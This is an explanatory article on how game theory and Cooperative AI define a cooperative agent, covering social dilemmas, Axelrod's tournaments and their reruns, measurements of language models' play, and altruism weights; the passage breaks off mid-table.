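# Formal definitions of a cooperative agent in game theory and Cooperative AI

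## What a definition of cooperativeness must settle

In everyday speech, a cooperative agent is one that works with others to their common benefit. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, needs a more exact definition. So does Cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. The definitions proposed in the two fields disagree mostly about mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. When interests coincide completely, an agent that pursues its own payoff helps everyone, and when one player's gain is always the other's loss, the players have nothing to cooperate about.

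Everything below belongs to non-cooperative game theory, in which players cannot sign binding agreements, so any cooperation has to come from their own choices. The term "cooperative game theory" is misleading here because it refers to the branch in which players can sign such agreements.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number representing how good the result is for that player. The most famous example, the prisoner's dilemma, grew out of an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised October 2025), Albert Tucker later added a story about prisoners to make it accessible to an audience of psychologists. In the story, police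 hold two robbers in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other robber, and confessing counts as defecting.

Four payoffs define the game. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate and P, the punishment, if both defect. A player who defects alone gets T, the temptation, and leaves the other with S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and with Row's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

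| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets more by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for Column. So two players who each maximise their own payoff get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

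A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. A player who switched to cooperating while the other still defected would get 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to defecting while the other still cooperated would get 5 instead of 3.

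A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement. No Pareto improvement exists from any of the other three cells. In the two cells where one player gets 5 and the other gets 0, any change that raises the lower payoff reduces the higher one.

Joint welfare combines the players' payoffs into one number, usually their sum. The sum is 6 under mutual cooperation, 5 when one player exploits the other, and 2 under mutual defection. Many writers also require that R exceed the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who always cooperated.

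With these payoffs, "cooperate" seems a natural name for the first action because, whatever the partner does, it lowers the player's own payoff but raises the partner's payoff and the total. A player who switches to it from defection loses 2 and gives the partner 3 more if the partner is cooperating, or loses 1 and gives the partner 4 more if the partner is defecting.

### Policies and repeated play

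Players who meet again can base their actions on what happened before. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history it may observe. "Always defect" and "cooperate with probability one half" are both policies. Two players who both follow the second expect 2.25 per round, the average of the four payoffs.

A policy that game theorists call GRIM cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. Suppose that after each round the probability of another is δ. Against GRIM, a player who always cooperates expects a total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once gets 5 and then at most 1 per round, for an expected total of at most 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating does at least as well when δ is ½ or more, which means the expected length of the game is at least two rounds. Two GRIM players are then in Nash equilibrium, and they cooperate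 for as long as the game lasts even if neither cares about the other. John Nash had already pointed this out in his comments on a draft of Flood's report. The argument fails if both players know in advance which round is the last. They defect in that round because defection can no longer be punished, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

Repetition makes cooperation possible for selfish players but does not guarantee it, since two players who always defect are still in equilibrium. Under the folk theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, any frequency of mutual cooperation between never and always is produced by some equilibrium. Knowing that an agent plays an equilibrium policy therefore gives very little information about whether it is cooperative.

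### Stag hunt and chicken

Two other games, the stag hunt and chicken, use the same labels with different payoffs. The stag hunt payoffs below come from the same encyclopedia entry, and the chicken payoffs come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017).

| Outcome (first player's payoff first) | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
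|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0, 5 | 0, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Only the second cooperates | 5, 0 | 3, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Equilibria without randomising | both defect | both cooperate; both defect | exactly one cooperates |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is more than 75% likely to do the same. A player who hunts hare because they expect the partner to do so does not harm a partner who is in fact hunting hare, since that partner gets 3 either way, so "defection" is a strange word for this choice.

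In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and swerving counts as cooperation. If the other driver will not swerve, swerving is the selfish choice, because it gives a driver a payoff of 1 instead of the 0 from a crash. It also gives the other driver 4. An observer therefore cannot tell from the swerve alone whether the driver was being generous or was afraid of the crash.

Leibo and colleagues sort the games by the motive for defecting. Greed is a motive when T > R, meaning that exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with one. Fear is a motive when P > S, meaning that mutual defection is better than being the only cooperator. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, chicken has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear.

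### Markov games, where no action carries a label

Outside these small tables, no action comes labelled "cooperate". Driving, trading and sharing a fishery take many steps, and each step changes the situation for the next. Researchers model such cases as Markov games, which have a set of states. At each step, every player observes all or part of the state and acts. The state and the joint action then determine each player's immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state. In the simplest version, a policy maps the current observation to probabilities of actions. A player's long-term payoff is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is its reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A matrix game is the special case with a single state.

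Gathering, a game that Leibo and colleagues built, shows why it is hard to call a single action cooperative. Two players move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. Each player has eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, standing still and firing a beam. Two hits from the beam remove a player for a while. Nobody scores for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. None of the eight actions is cooperative in itself. A step towards an apple is harmless when apples are plentiful and perhaps greedy when they are scarce. Leibo and colleagues therefore claim that "Cooperativeness is a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions."

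The researchers classified policies by how often they fired the beam. A policy that fires less than a lower threshold is cooperative, one that fires more than a higher threshold is defecting, and one in between is neither. They then matched policies that had learned with plenty of apples against policies that had learned in scarcity, and used the average payoffs as estimates of R, S, T and P. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if payoffs estimated this way satisfy the usual inequalities for a dilemma. The payoffs in Gathering did, and formed a prisoner's dilemma, as did those in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more from a capture if both are near the prey. Yet the same factor encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other, so the two-by-two table had left out something that affects cooperation.

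The beam count works because a person looked at Gathering and saw that the beam was the hostile move. Other researchers have tried to avoid that step by starting from payoffs. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) counts a pair of policies as cooperative when it maximises the sum of the two players' long-term payoffs. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, set three conditions on the policies that they label cooperation and defection:

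- an agent that switches to cooperation raises the total;
- for every agent there is some behaviour by the others against which it would gain by defecting;
- everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

The prisoner's dilemma above meets all three conditions. The stag hunt above fails the first, because a player who hunts the stag alone lowers the total from 6 to 3. It still satisfies the inequalities that Leibo and colleagues use, so which games count as cooperation problems also depends on the definition.

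In these larger games cooperation also comes in degrees. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that how cooperative an agent is may vary over time. Willis and colleagues use a maximum as the reference point, treating a group of policies as fully cooperative if it earns as much in total as policies trained to maximise the total.

### Comparing one player's payoff with another's

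A total of the players' payoffs is meaningful only if a point for one player is worth as much as a point for another, and the definition of a game doesn't guarantee this. Payoffs in game theory usually represent preferences, including preferences between gambles, and multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten doesn't change the preferences they represent.

If Column's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are multiplied by ten, defection is still the better choice for both players, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is still a Pareto improvement on it. But the sums of the two players' payoffs change. Mutual cooperation now totals 33, and the outcome in which Row cooperates and Column defects totals 50, so a rule that maximises the sum would have Row cooperate and get 0 every time.

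Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two kinds of comparison. Adding payoffs requires comparable differences, because a gain of one unit must mean the same for both players, but each player's zero can lie anywhere. A rule that favours whoever is worst off requires comparable levels, because applying it means identifying that player. Adding 100 to all of Column's original payoffs doesn't change how outcomes rank by sum, but it makes Row the worse-off player in every cell, so the worst-off rule selects the outcome in which Row defects and Column cooperates. Nash equilibrium and Pareto improvement require neither kind of comparison, because they compare each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs. Multiplying a partner's payoff by a weight and adding it to one's own also requires comparable differences.

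Economists have long disagreed about whether comparisons of utility between people are meaningful. Harsanyi defends them and names Lionel Robbins as a very influential opponent. People make these comparisons whenever they ask which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, and in his view their frequent mistakes do not make the question meaningless. He concedes that some cases may be impossible to settle. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, treats comparisons as part of bargaining, where people have to decide how badly they want a thing, and distinguishes comparisons that aim at the largest total from those that aim at a fair division.

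For artificial agents, the assumption that payoffs share a common unit can be harmless or serious. In the game Gathering, the programmers made an apple worth 1 point to either player, so adding the scores is reasonable. Two software agents bargaining for different people have no common unit unless somebody supplies one, such as money, and even then a pound is not worth the same to everyone.

### The choices behind a definition

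A definition of a cooperative agent must specify whether "cooperative" describes the agent's policy, its objective (the quantity it tries to maximise, which may differ from its own material payoff) or the outcome it helps to bring about. For example, a selfish GRIM player and an agent that values its partner's payoff can make the same moves for a thousand rounds. A definition based on objectives would still distinguish them, even though their policies look the same on that record.

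The definition must also specify which games it covers. Refusing to swerve in Chicken and hunting hare in the Stag Hunt are both called defection, but they have little in common with confessing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Evidence from one game may not apply to another. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli warns that language models respond to a game's framing as well as its payoffs, that the classic games are probably in their training data, and that an agent may cooperate only because it is bad at strategy.

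Whether an agent counts as cooperative can depend on its partners as well as on the game. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round with a GRIM player, who also earns 3, but it earns 0 with a constant defector, who earns 5. Tilli notes that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, so any claim that an agent is cooperative must include some description of the other players.

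A definition must also settle whose welfare counts. In Tucker's story, the two robbers cooperate by keeping silent, and the payoff table leaves out the bank they robbed. Cooperation that lowers the welfare of agents outside the group is collusion, and a definition has to include or exclude it.

Five positions give different answers to these questions:

- An agent is cooperative if it responds to its partners in certain ways, such as never being the first to defect, a property that Robert Axelrod identified in the successful entries to his computer tournaments of the early 1980s.
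- An agent is cooperative if its objective gives others' payoffs a positive weight alongside its own.
- An agent is cooperative if it looks for Pareto improvements and acts on them.
- An agent is cooperative if what it does raises joint welfare above what it would otherwise have been.
- Cooperativeness has two parts, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* keeps separate: what an agent is able to do, and what it tends to do.

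## Cooperativeness as a way of responding to partners: Axelrod's properties

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had written about the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs that would play it over many rounds, so that he could learn how to play it well. From the results he drew a short list of properties that the successful programs shared, and researchers now use that list to describe how cooperative an agent is. Under this list, cooperativeness is a property of an agent's policy, specifically of how the agent opens, responds to a defection, and treats a partner who resumes cooperating.

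### The two tournaments

Axelrod received 14 programs and added RANDOM, which cooperated half the time. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the table above. He ranked the programs by their total points over all matches, so outscoring a particular partner earned no extra points. Two programs that cooperate in every round of a match get 600 points each, and two that defect in every round get 200 each.

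Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. Tit for Tat averaged 504 points per match. The top eight programs, all of which Axelrod classed as "nice", averaged between 472 and 504, and the best of the rest averaged 401.

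For a second tournament, Axelrod gave the entrants the results of the first and his explanation for them. He also stopped telling them how long the matches would last, so that nobody could plan a defection for the final round. The field grew to 63 programs, and Tit for Tat won again.

### Nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear

Axelrod's 1984 book, as quoted by Rapoport and colleagues, attributes Tit for Tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". A nice program is never the first to defect, which keeps it out of needless conflict. A retaliatory program, which other writers call provocable, answers a defection with a defection, giving its partner less reason to defect again. A forgiving program returns to cooperation afterwards. A clear program is easy enough to understand that its partner can work out what it is doing and see the benefit of cooperating with it.

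Tit for Tat has all four properties. It cooperates in the first round and never defects unless its partner has just defected. It punishes a defection in the next round and returns to cooperation after a single cooperative move from the partner. The rule can be stated in one sentence, and a partner can learn it by watching a few rounds.

Later papers give the list differently. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, count five properties, adding "non-envious" (a program does not try to outscore its partner) and replacing the 1984 passage's "clear" with "simple". Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, also list four items, but these are the suggestions for players that Axelrod derived from the properties: not to be envious, not to be the first to defect, to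 reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever. "Not envious" therefore comes from Axelrod's advice to players rather than from the 1984 passage, which explains why one program won.

Tit for Tat does satisfy the extra condition, and does so strictly, because it can never finish ahead of its partner. It defects only in the round after its partner defects, so by the end of a match it has defected either as often as the partner or one time fewer. The two scores are equal unless the partner defected in the last round, in which case Tit for Tat finishes exactly 5 points behind.

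Axelrod classed the programs that came second and sixth in the first tournament as nice, although a strict reading of "never the first to defect" would exclude them. Each scored 600 points against Tit for Tat, which scored 595. Those scores follow from 198 rounds of mutual cooperation and then two defections by the program, since Tit for Tat has time to answer only the first. He must therefore have allowed nice programs to defect in the closing rounds.

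### From properties to rates

To measure these properties, a researcher has to say which moves count. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, did this for three language models. A defection is "uncalled" in their scheme if it follows a cooperative move by the other player or opens the match. They then score a player on five dimensions:

- **Nice** is 1 for a match in which the player is not the first to defect and 0 for any other match.
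- **Retaliatory** is the number of reactions divided by the number of provocations. A provocation is an uncalled defection by the partner, and a reaction is a defection by the player immediately after it.
- **Troublemaking** is the number of uncalled defections by the player divided by the number of occasions for one, meaning rounds that follow a cooperative move by the partner.
- **Emulative** is the number of rounds in which the player copies the partner's previous move, divided by N − 1, where N is the number of rounds.
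- **Forgiving** weighs the defections that the player forgave against "penalties". A penalty occurs when a partner who has defected goes back to cooperating and the player keeps defecting.

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, define some of the same words differently. Their niceness is the frequency with which a player cooperates in the first round, so a player that defects without cause in the second round can still count as perfectly nice. Their forgivingness is the share of the partner's defections the player answers with cooperation in the next round, and their retaliation counts the defections it answers with defection. A player that always punishes a defection once and then returns to cooperating therefore scores zero on forgivingness.

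A short match shows how much this matters. Suppose that a partner cooperates twice, defects twice, and then cooperates for the remaining four rounds, whatever the other player does. Three policies would meet it like this, where C is cooperation and D is defection:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C |
| Tit for Tat | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |
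| GRIM | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |

Tit for Tat gets 3, 3, 0, 1, 5, 3, 3 and 3, a total of 21, and its partner gets the same total. Both of the partner's defections are provocations, because each follows a cooperative move by Tit for Tat, and Tit for Tat reacts to both. Before the final round, the partner cooperates five times (in rounds 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7), and each of these moves is an occasion for troublemaking in the next round. Tit for Tat defects on none of these occasions, and GRIM defects on three.

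| | Tit for Tat | GRIM | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice (Fontana and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retaliatory (Fontana and colleagues) | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| Penalties, counting every round | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Troublemaking | 0/5 | 3/5 | 0/5 |
| Emulative | 7/7 | 4/7 | 5/7 |
| Forgivingness (Singh and colleagues) | 0/2 | 0/2 | 2/2 |
| Own points | 21 | 27 | 18 |
| Partner's points | 21 | 12 | 28 |

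By Singh and colleagues' measure, Tit for Tat is as unforgiving as GRIM, which never cooperates again after its partner defects. The penalty count distinguishes the two and is closer to what Axelrod meant, because he called Tit for Tat forgiving even though it always punishes a defection before cooperating again. GRIM also counts as both nice and troublemaking, because it is never the first to defect but keeps defecting against a partner who has gone back to cooperating.

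When two Tit for Tat players meet, neither ever defects, so their rates of retaliation and forgiveness cannot be measured, and their record is the same as that of two players that always cooperate. A tester therefore has to supply partners that defect, and the choice of partners affects the scores.

Fontana and colleagues had three now-old models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, play against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 1. They ran 100 matches of 100 rounds at each setting and told each model to get as many points as possible in the long run. The models were seldom the first to defect. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became forgiving once the partner cooperated often, while Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless the partner cooperated in every round. No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once at any setting.

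Because these partners acted at random, nothing a player did, including punishing or forgiving them, could change their later moves. Defecting therefore earned more points in every round, just as it does in a single game. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have defected from the start and scored zero for niceness. The high scores may show a friendly disposition, or they may show that the models failed to find the strategy that maximises points. One of the paper's checks supports the second reading for Llama 2. Against a partner that always defected, the model soon learned to defect when its prompt held only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt held the whole history, it drifted back to cooperating and was cooperating fully after about round 50.

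Singh and colleagues' results are harder to use. They describe language models as nice, provocable and generous after playing them against 240 established strategies. But their table gives a forgiveness score of 0 to a player that always cooperates, while their definition implies a score of 100% against any partner that defects. They also compared the models with ten people, and they report in one place that the models adapted to a change of opponent more slowly than people did and in another that the models adapted faster.

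### Why "clear" has no formula

Both papers leave clarity out of their measures. Clarity concerns what the partner understands, which is not in the record of a match, while the other three properties concern moves, which anyone can count from that record. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, a later paper that repeats Axelrod's four properties, explains clarity as "strategic transparency" without specifying to whom the strategy has to be transparent.

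The emulative score doesn't measure how easy a player is to understand, even though Tit for Tat gets the maximum. A player that always does the opposite of its partner's last move would score 0 and be just as easy to understand, and in the match above the player that always cooperates scores only 5/7 although no policy is simpler. Program length doesn't measure this either. Tit for Tat and a generator of pseudo-random moves both take hardly any code, but no partner could predict the generator's moves.

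A more direct test of clarity would measure how well a partner can predict the player's next move after a given number of rounds. The result would depend on the partner, since a program may detect a pattern that a person misses. It would also depend on which moves the partner had tried. Until a partner defects, GRIM behaves exactly like a player that always cooperates, and a partner who defects once to tell the two apart permanently loses GRIM's cooperation. So a policy can be simple to state but hard to discover safely, which means that simplicity and clarity are different properties.

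### The second tournament, 25,000 times over

Axelrod's tournaments were single events with some randomness, and for decades nobody could check how much the outcome depended on luck. The code for the first tournament has disappeared, but Knight and colleagues recovered the 63 Fortran programs from the second, got them to run on modern computers without rewriting the strategies, and repeated the tournament 25,000 times.

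Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's program (file name k42r), which had come third in the original tournament, won about 31%. Borufsen's program behaves much like Tit for Tat but has ways of escaping long exchanges of defections. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether its partner seems random or hostile and, if so, switches to defecting. With different random numbers, it might have won the original tournament. The entry that had originally come second fell to twelfth, and the researchers found a bug in its surviving code that may help explain the difference.

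The reruns support much of what Axelrod observed. The leading programs cooperated almost perfectly with one another, and programs that cooperated less than half the time were all near the bottom. But the field as a whole was cooperative, with an average cooperation rate of 75%. Tit for Tat's win in the first tournament had shaped the field it faced in the second. Entrants had read about the win, and many designed programs that resembled Tit for Tat or cooperated well with programs like it.

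Knight and colleagues added to this population every possible set of one to four newcomers from a library of 209 other strategies, running nearly 79 million tournaments in all. Tit for Tat still won between 61% and 85% of them, depending on the number of newcomers. When all 209 joined at once, for a field of 272, most of the top places went to strategies that researchers had trained by computer search, and the best of Axelrod's original entries, k42r, came 16th. The top strategies cooperated with strong partners and seem to have exploited weak ones. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), had already reported a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, in which Tit for Tat never came first.

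The results also depended on the tournament format. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament, divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and had the group winners meet in a final. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, Tit for Tat won 11% of the time. The eight nice programs still took 99.7% of the wins, so the change of format weakened the case for niceness much less than the case for Tit for Tat. The two most frequent winners, with 30% and 25%, were the programs that defected against Tit for Tat in the last two rounds. These late defections decided the final when it consisted mostly of nice programs.

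### Noise and the variants of Tit for Tat

Noise means that a player sometimes makes the opposite of the move it intended. If two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, just as the first goes back to cooperating, and the retaliation provokes another. They then take turns defecting and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A second accident may restore mutual cooperation, or it may leave both defecting until a third. In a long enough match, all four combinations of moves become equally common, however rare the accidents are, and the players average 2.25 points, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

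When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of error on each move, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Several programs from the middle of the ranking rose to the top, and k42r, in tenth place, finished ahead of Tit for Tat. The winner cooperated 61% of the time and Tit for Tat 70%. The researchers caution that adding errors is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, who would probably have included error correction if the rules had mentioned errors.

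Game theorists have proposed many variants of Tit for Tat to deal with the problem. Tit for Two Tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Generous Tit for Tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, commonly one time in three, because a higher rate would let a partner gain from occasional defections. A partner who defects once against a cooperating player gains 2 points in that round, then loses 3 in the next if the partner goes back to cooperating and the player retaliates. If the player retaliates two times in three, the expected loss is also 2.

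Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats its last move after getting 5 or 3 and changes it after getting 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by accident, it gets 5 and defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and return to cooperation. The strategy does poorly against constant defectors, because it cooperates with them every second round and averages half a point per round. A third variant, Gradual, punishes each new defection with a longer run of defections than the last, then cooperates twice to restore cooperation.

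These policies balance retaliation and forgiveness differently, and Axelrod's list does not determine which balance is right. That depends on how often moves go wrong and who the partners are.

### Revised advice from 45,000 tournaments

To find out which traits help in general, Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran 45,686 tournaments with 195 strategies. For each trial they drew at random the number of strategies, which ones took part, how many rounds a match lasted, how likely errors were and, for some tournaments, how likely the match was to end after each round. The 2024 version of the study, by Glynatsi and colleagues, counts 45,600 tournaments and ends with five pieces of advice:

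- Be a little envious.
- Be nice if there is no noise or if matches are long.
- Reciprocate both cooperation and defection, but punish more readily in short matches and be more generous when there is noise.
- It is fine to be clever.
- Adapt to the field by cooperating about as often as the average player in it.

This list reverses two of Axelrod's suggestions, those against envy and against cleverness. It keeps niceness and reciprocity, but only under certain conditions. The last item is new, and it implies that an agent can't know the ideal amount of cooperation without knowing the other players.

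The advice about noise needs care because, in the 2020 version, the chance that a move would flip could be anything from 0 to 1. At one half, every strategy plays at random. Above one half, a strategy mostly does the opposite of what its designer intended, so a program written to defect will mostly cooperate. Glynatsi and Knight point out that the top strategies in their noisy ranking ranked high because of tournaments with noise above one half and did poorly below it. When they kept only tournaments with noise below one half, none of the original top 15 strategies remained on the list.

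The 2024 version uses only noisy tournaments with an error rate of at most 10%, about 1,150 of them, and its top-ranked strategies are different again. Strategies that kept cooperating after mutual cooperation tended to rank worse over the full range of noise, but better when the error rate was 10% or less. The later figures are therefore the better guide to agents that make occasional mistakes.

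Both versions are also limited by their sample of 195 strategies, which are the ones people happened to contribute to a software library. Ten of the top 15 strategies in the noiseless tournaments came from a project that had trained them against others in the same library, and the researchers acknowledge that this made their success there unsurprising. "The average player" is the average of that collection, and agents in other settings may not resemble it.

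### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, a family of policies that further challenge the idea of cooperativeness as a way of responding. Such a policy cooperates with probabilities that depend only on the last round and are set so that the two players' long-run payoffs stand in a fixed linear relation, whatever the partner does. An extortionate version fixes the relation in its own favour, for example by ensuring that its gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always twice the partner's.

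One policy that does this cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after its partner has exploited it, 1/3 after it has exploited its partner, and 0 after mutual defection. In the long run, against a partner that always cooperates, it cooperates in three rounds out of four and averages 3.5 points to the partner's 2.25. Few people would call this policy cooperative, even though it responds to its partner, cooperates most of the time, and leaves the partner better off than mutual defection would. A definition that counted only responsiveness or the rate of cooperation would have trouble excluding it. A niceness requirement does exclude it, because the policy sometimes defects after a round of mutual cooperation.

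Extortion has not done well in tournaments. When two of these extortioners meet, each one's gain would have to be twice the other's, so both gains are zero and each player gets 1 point. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that zero-determinant strategies miss the top ranks because they try to exploit everyone and cannot return to mutual cooperation with strong partners. Knight and colleagues added a set of strategies, including several zero-determinant ones, to the field of Axelrod's second tournament, and the zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking. One came first, but it was a generous version, which accepts the larger share of any shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3.

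### Does scoring well show that an agent is cooperative?

Axelrod's list is based on tournament success. Programs competed for the highest total of their own payoffs, and the properties explain why some of them achieved it in a particular field of entrants. This doesn't establish that those programs were also the most cooperative. If success measured cooperativeness, the later results would make envy and cleverness cooperative traits, and a program that exploits weak partners would be more cooperative than Tit for Tat whenever enough weak partners were present.

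A program can score well without being the most cooperative. In the match worked out above, GRIM earned the most points by continuing to defect against a partner that had gone back to cooperating. In the reruns by Knight and colleagues, the program that cooperated most often among the top 15, in 95% of rounds, came twelfth, and the one that cooperated least often, in 80%, came fifth. Programs can also score well through collusion. In 2004, a team from Southampton University took the top three places by entering programs that recognised one another, some of which sacrificed their own scores to raise a teammate's.

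The properties also differ in how closely they relate to cooperation. Niceness and forgiveness describe cooperative moves, but retaliation is a defection, and in the prisoner's dilemma every defection lowers the players' combined payoff for that round. Axelrod included retaliation because of its effect on the partner's later behaviour. Against partners that cannot change, such as the random ones Fontana and colleagues used, it has no such effect and simply harms the partner.

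Defenders of the list can reply that a cooperative policy is of little use if it cannot survive. In a population where some players always defect, every pair meets for ten rounds, and policies with higher scores gradually replace the others, players that always cooperate disappear. They get 30 points each when they meet one another and nothing from a defector, who gets 50. Two defectors get 10 each, so defectors score more on average whatever the mixture. Tit for Tat players also get 30 from one another, but they lose only the first round to a defector and get 9 points to its 14. Tit for Tat spreads if more than one player in 17 uses it, because its users then score more on average than the defectors.

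This is a good argument for wanting cooperative agents to retaliate. Even a designer who cares only about the group might prefer Tit for Tat to unconditional cooperation, since unconditional cooperators help defectors thrive and replace them. But the argument is about how to sustain cooperation, and it assumes that we can already recognise it. On this argument, cooperation among certain partners lasts only if agents retaliate, and how much retaliation is necessary depends on those partners and on the rate of error.

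The remaining properties give a fairly modest definition. An agent behaves cooperatively if it does not defect first and returns to cooperation when its partner does. Anyone can check this from the record, provided that the agent's partners gave it occasions to behave otherwise. The record does not show whether the agent cooperated for its partner's sake or, like the selfish GRIM player described earlier, for its own.

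## Cooperativeness as weight on others' payoffs

Many researchers look at an agent's objective instead of its moves. They describe the agent by its altruism weight, written α. This is the number by which the agent multiplies the other players' payoffs before adding them to its own. In a two-player game, the agent maximises

own payoff + α × partner's payoff.

In a game with more than two players, the agent adds α times the payoff of every other player to its own. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, while one with α = 1 values every other player's payoff as much as its own and so maximises joint welfare. Under this definition, an agent is cooperative if its α is positive, and a higher α makes it more cooperative.

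An agent with a negative α is spiteful and will give up some of its own payoff to reduce its partner's. In the stag hunt above, a hunter whose partner is hunting stag gets 4 by joining in and 3 by hunting hare. Choosing hare lowers the hunter's payoff by 1 and the partner's by 4, so a hunter with α below −1/4 prefers hare. The same threshold applies in chicken to a driver who is sure the other will not swerve, because crashing instead of swerving also lowers the driver's payoff by 1 and the other's by 4. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, note that the formula extends naturally to spite, although several theorems about altruists do not.

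### What one number can predict

The best argument for this definition is that α has a meaning in every game whose payoffs share a unit, whereas niceness and forgiveness apply only to games whose moves have been labelled "cooperate" or "defect". An observer who knows α, the payoffs and what the agent expects the others to do can predict what the agent will do in a game it has never played.

In the stag hunt, for example, a selfish player needs to be 75% confident that the other player will hunt stag before doing so itself. For an altruist, this threshold falls to 3/(4(1 + α)), which is 50% when α is 1/2 and 37.5% when α is 1. In chicken, a player with α above 1/2 swerves regardless of what it expects the other driver to do.

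These predictions assume that the agent has the same α in every game and is good at pursuing its objective. A researcher could test the first assumption by estimating α in some games and predicting choices in others, although inferring α from behaviour is difficult. The training experiments described below do not test it, because the researchers set α themselves and trained and measured the agents in the same game.

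### The prisoner's dilemma at different weights

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an altruist facing a cooperator scores 3 + 3α on its own objective if it cooperates and 5 if it defects, so cooperating is at least as good when α is at least 2/3. Against a defector, it scores 5α if it cooperates and 1 + α if it defects, so cooperating is at least as good when α is at least 1/4.

An agent with α below 1/4 therefore always defects, and one with α above 2/3 always cooperates. Between those values, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, the opposite of what Tit for Tat does. This is because cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own payoff by less, and raises the partner's by more, than cooperating with a cooperator does.

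Two agents with α = 1/2 are in effect playing chicken. Their game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each of them one player exploits the other. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 2/3 and averages about 2.56 points, much more than the 1 point each of two selfish players gets. Still, moderate altruism doesn't produce a moderate version of mutual cooperation.

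The same calculation gives thresholds for the other two games. The last two rows give measures explained below.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| α needed to cooperate with a cooperator | 2/3 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
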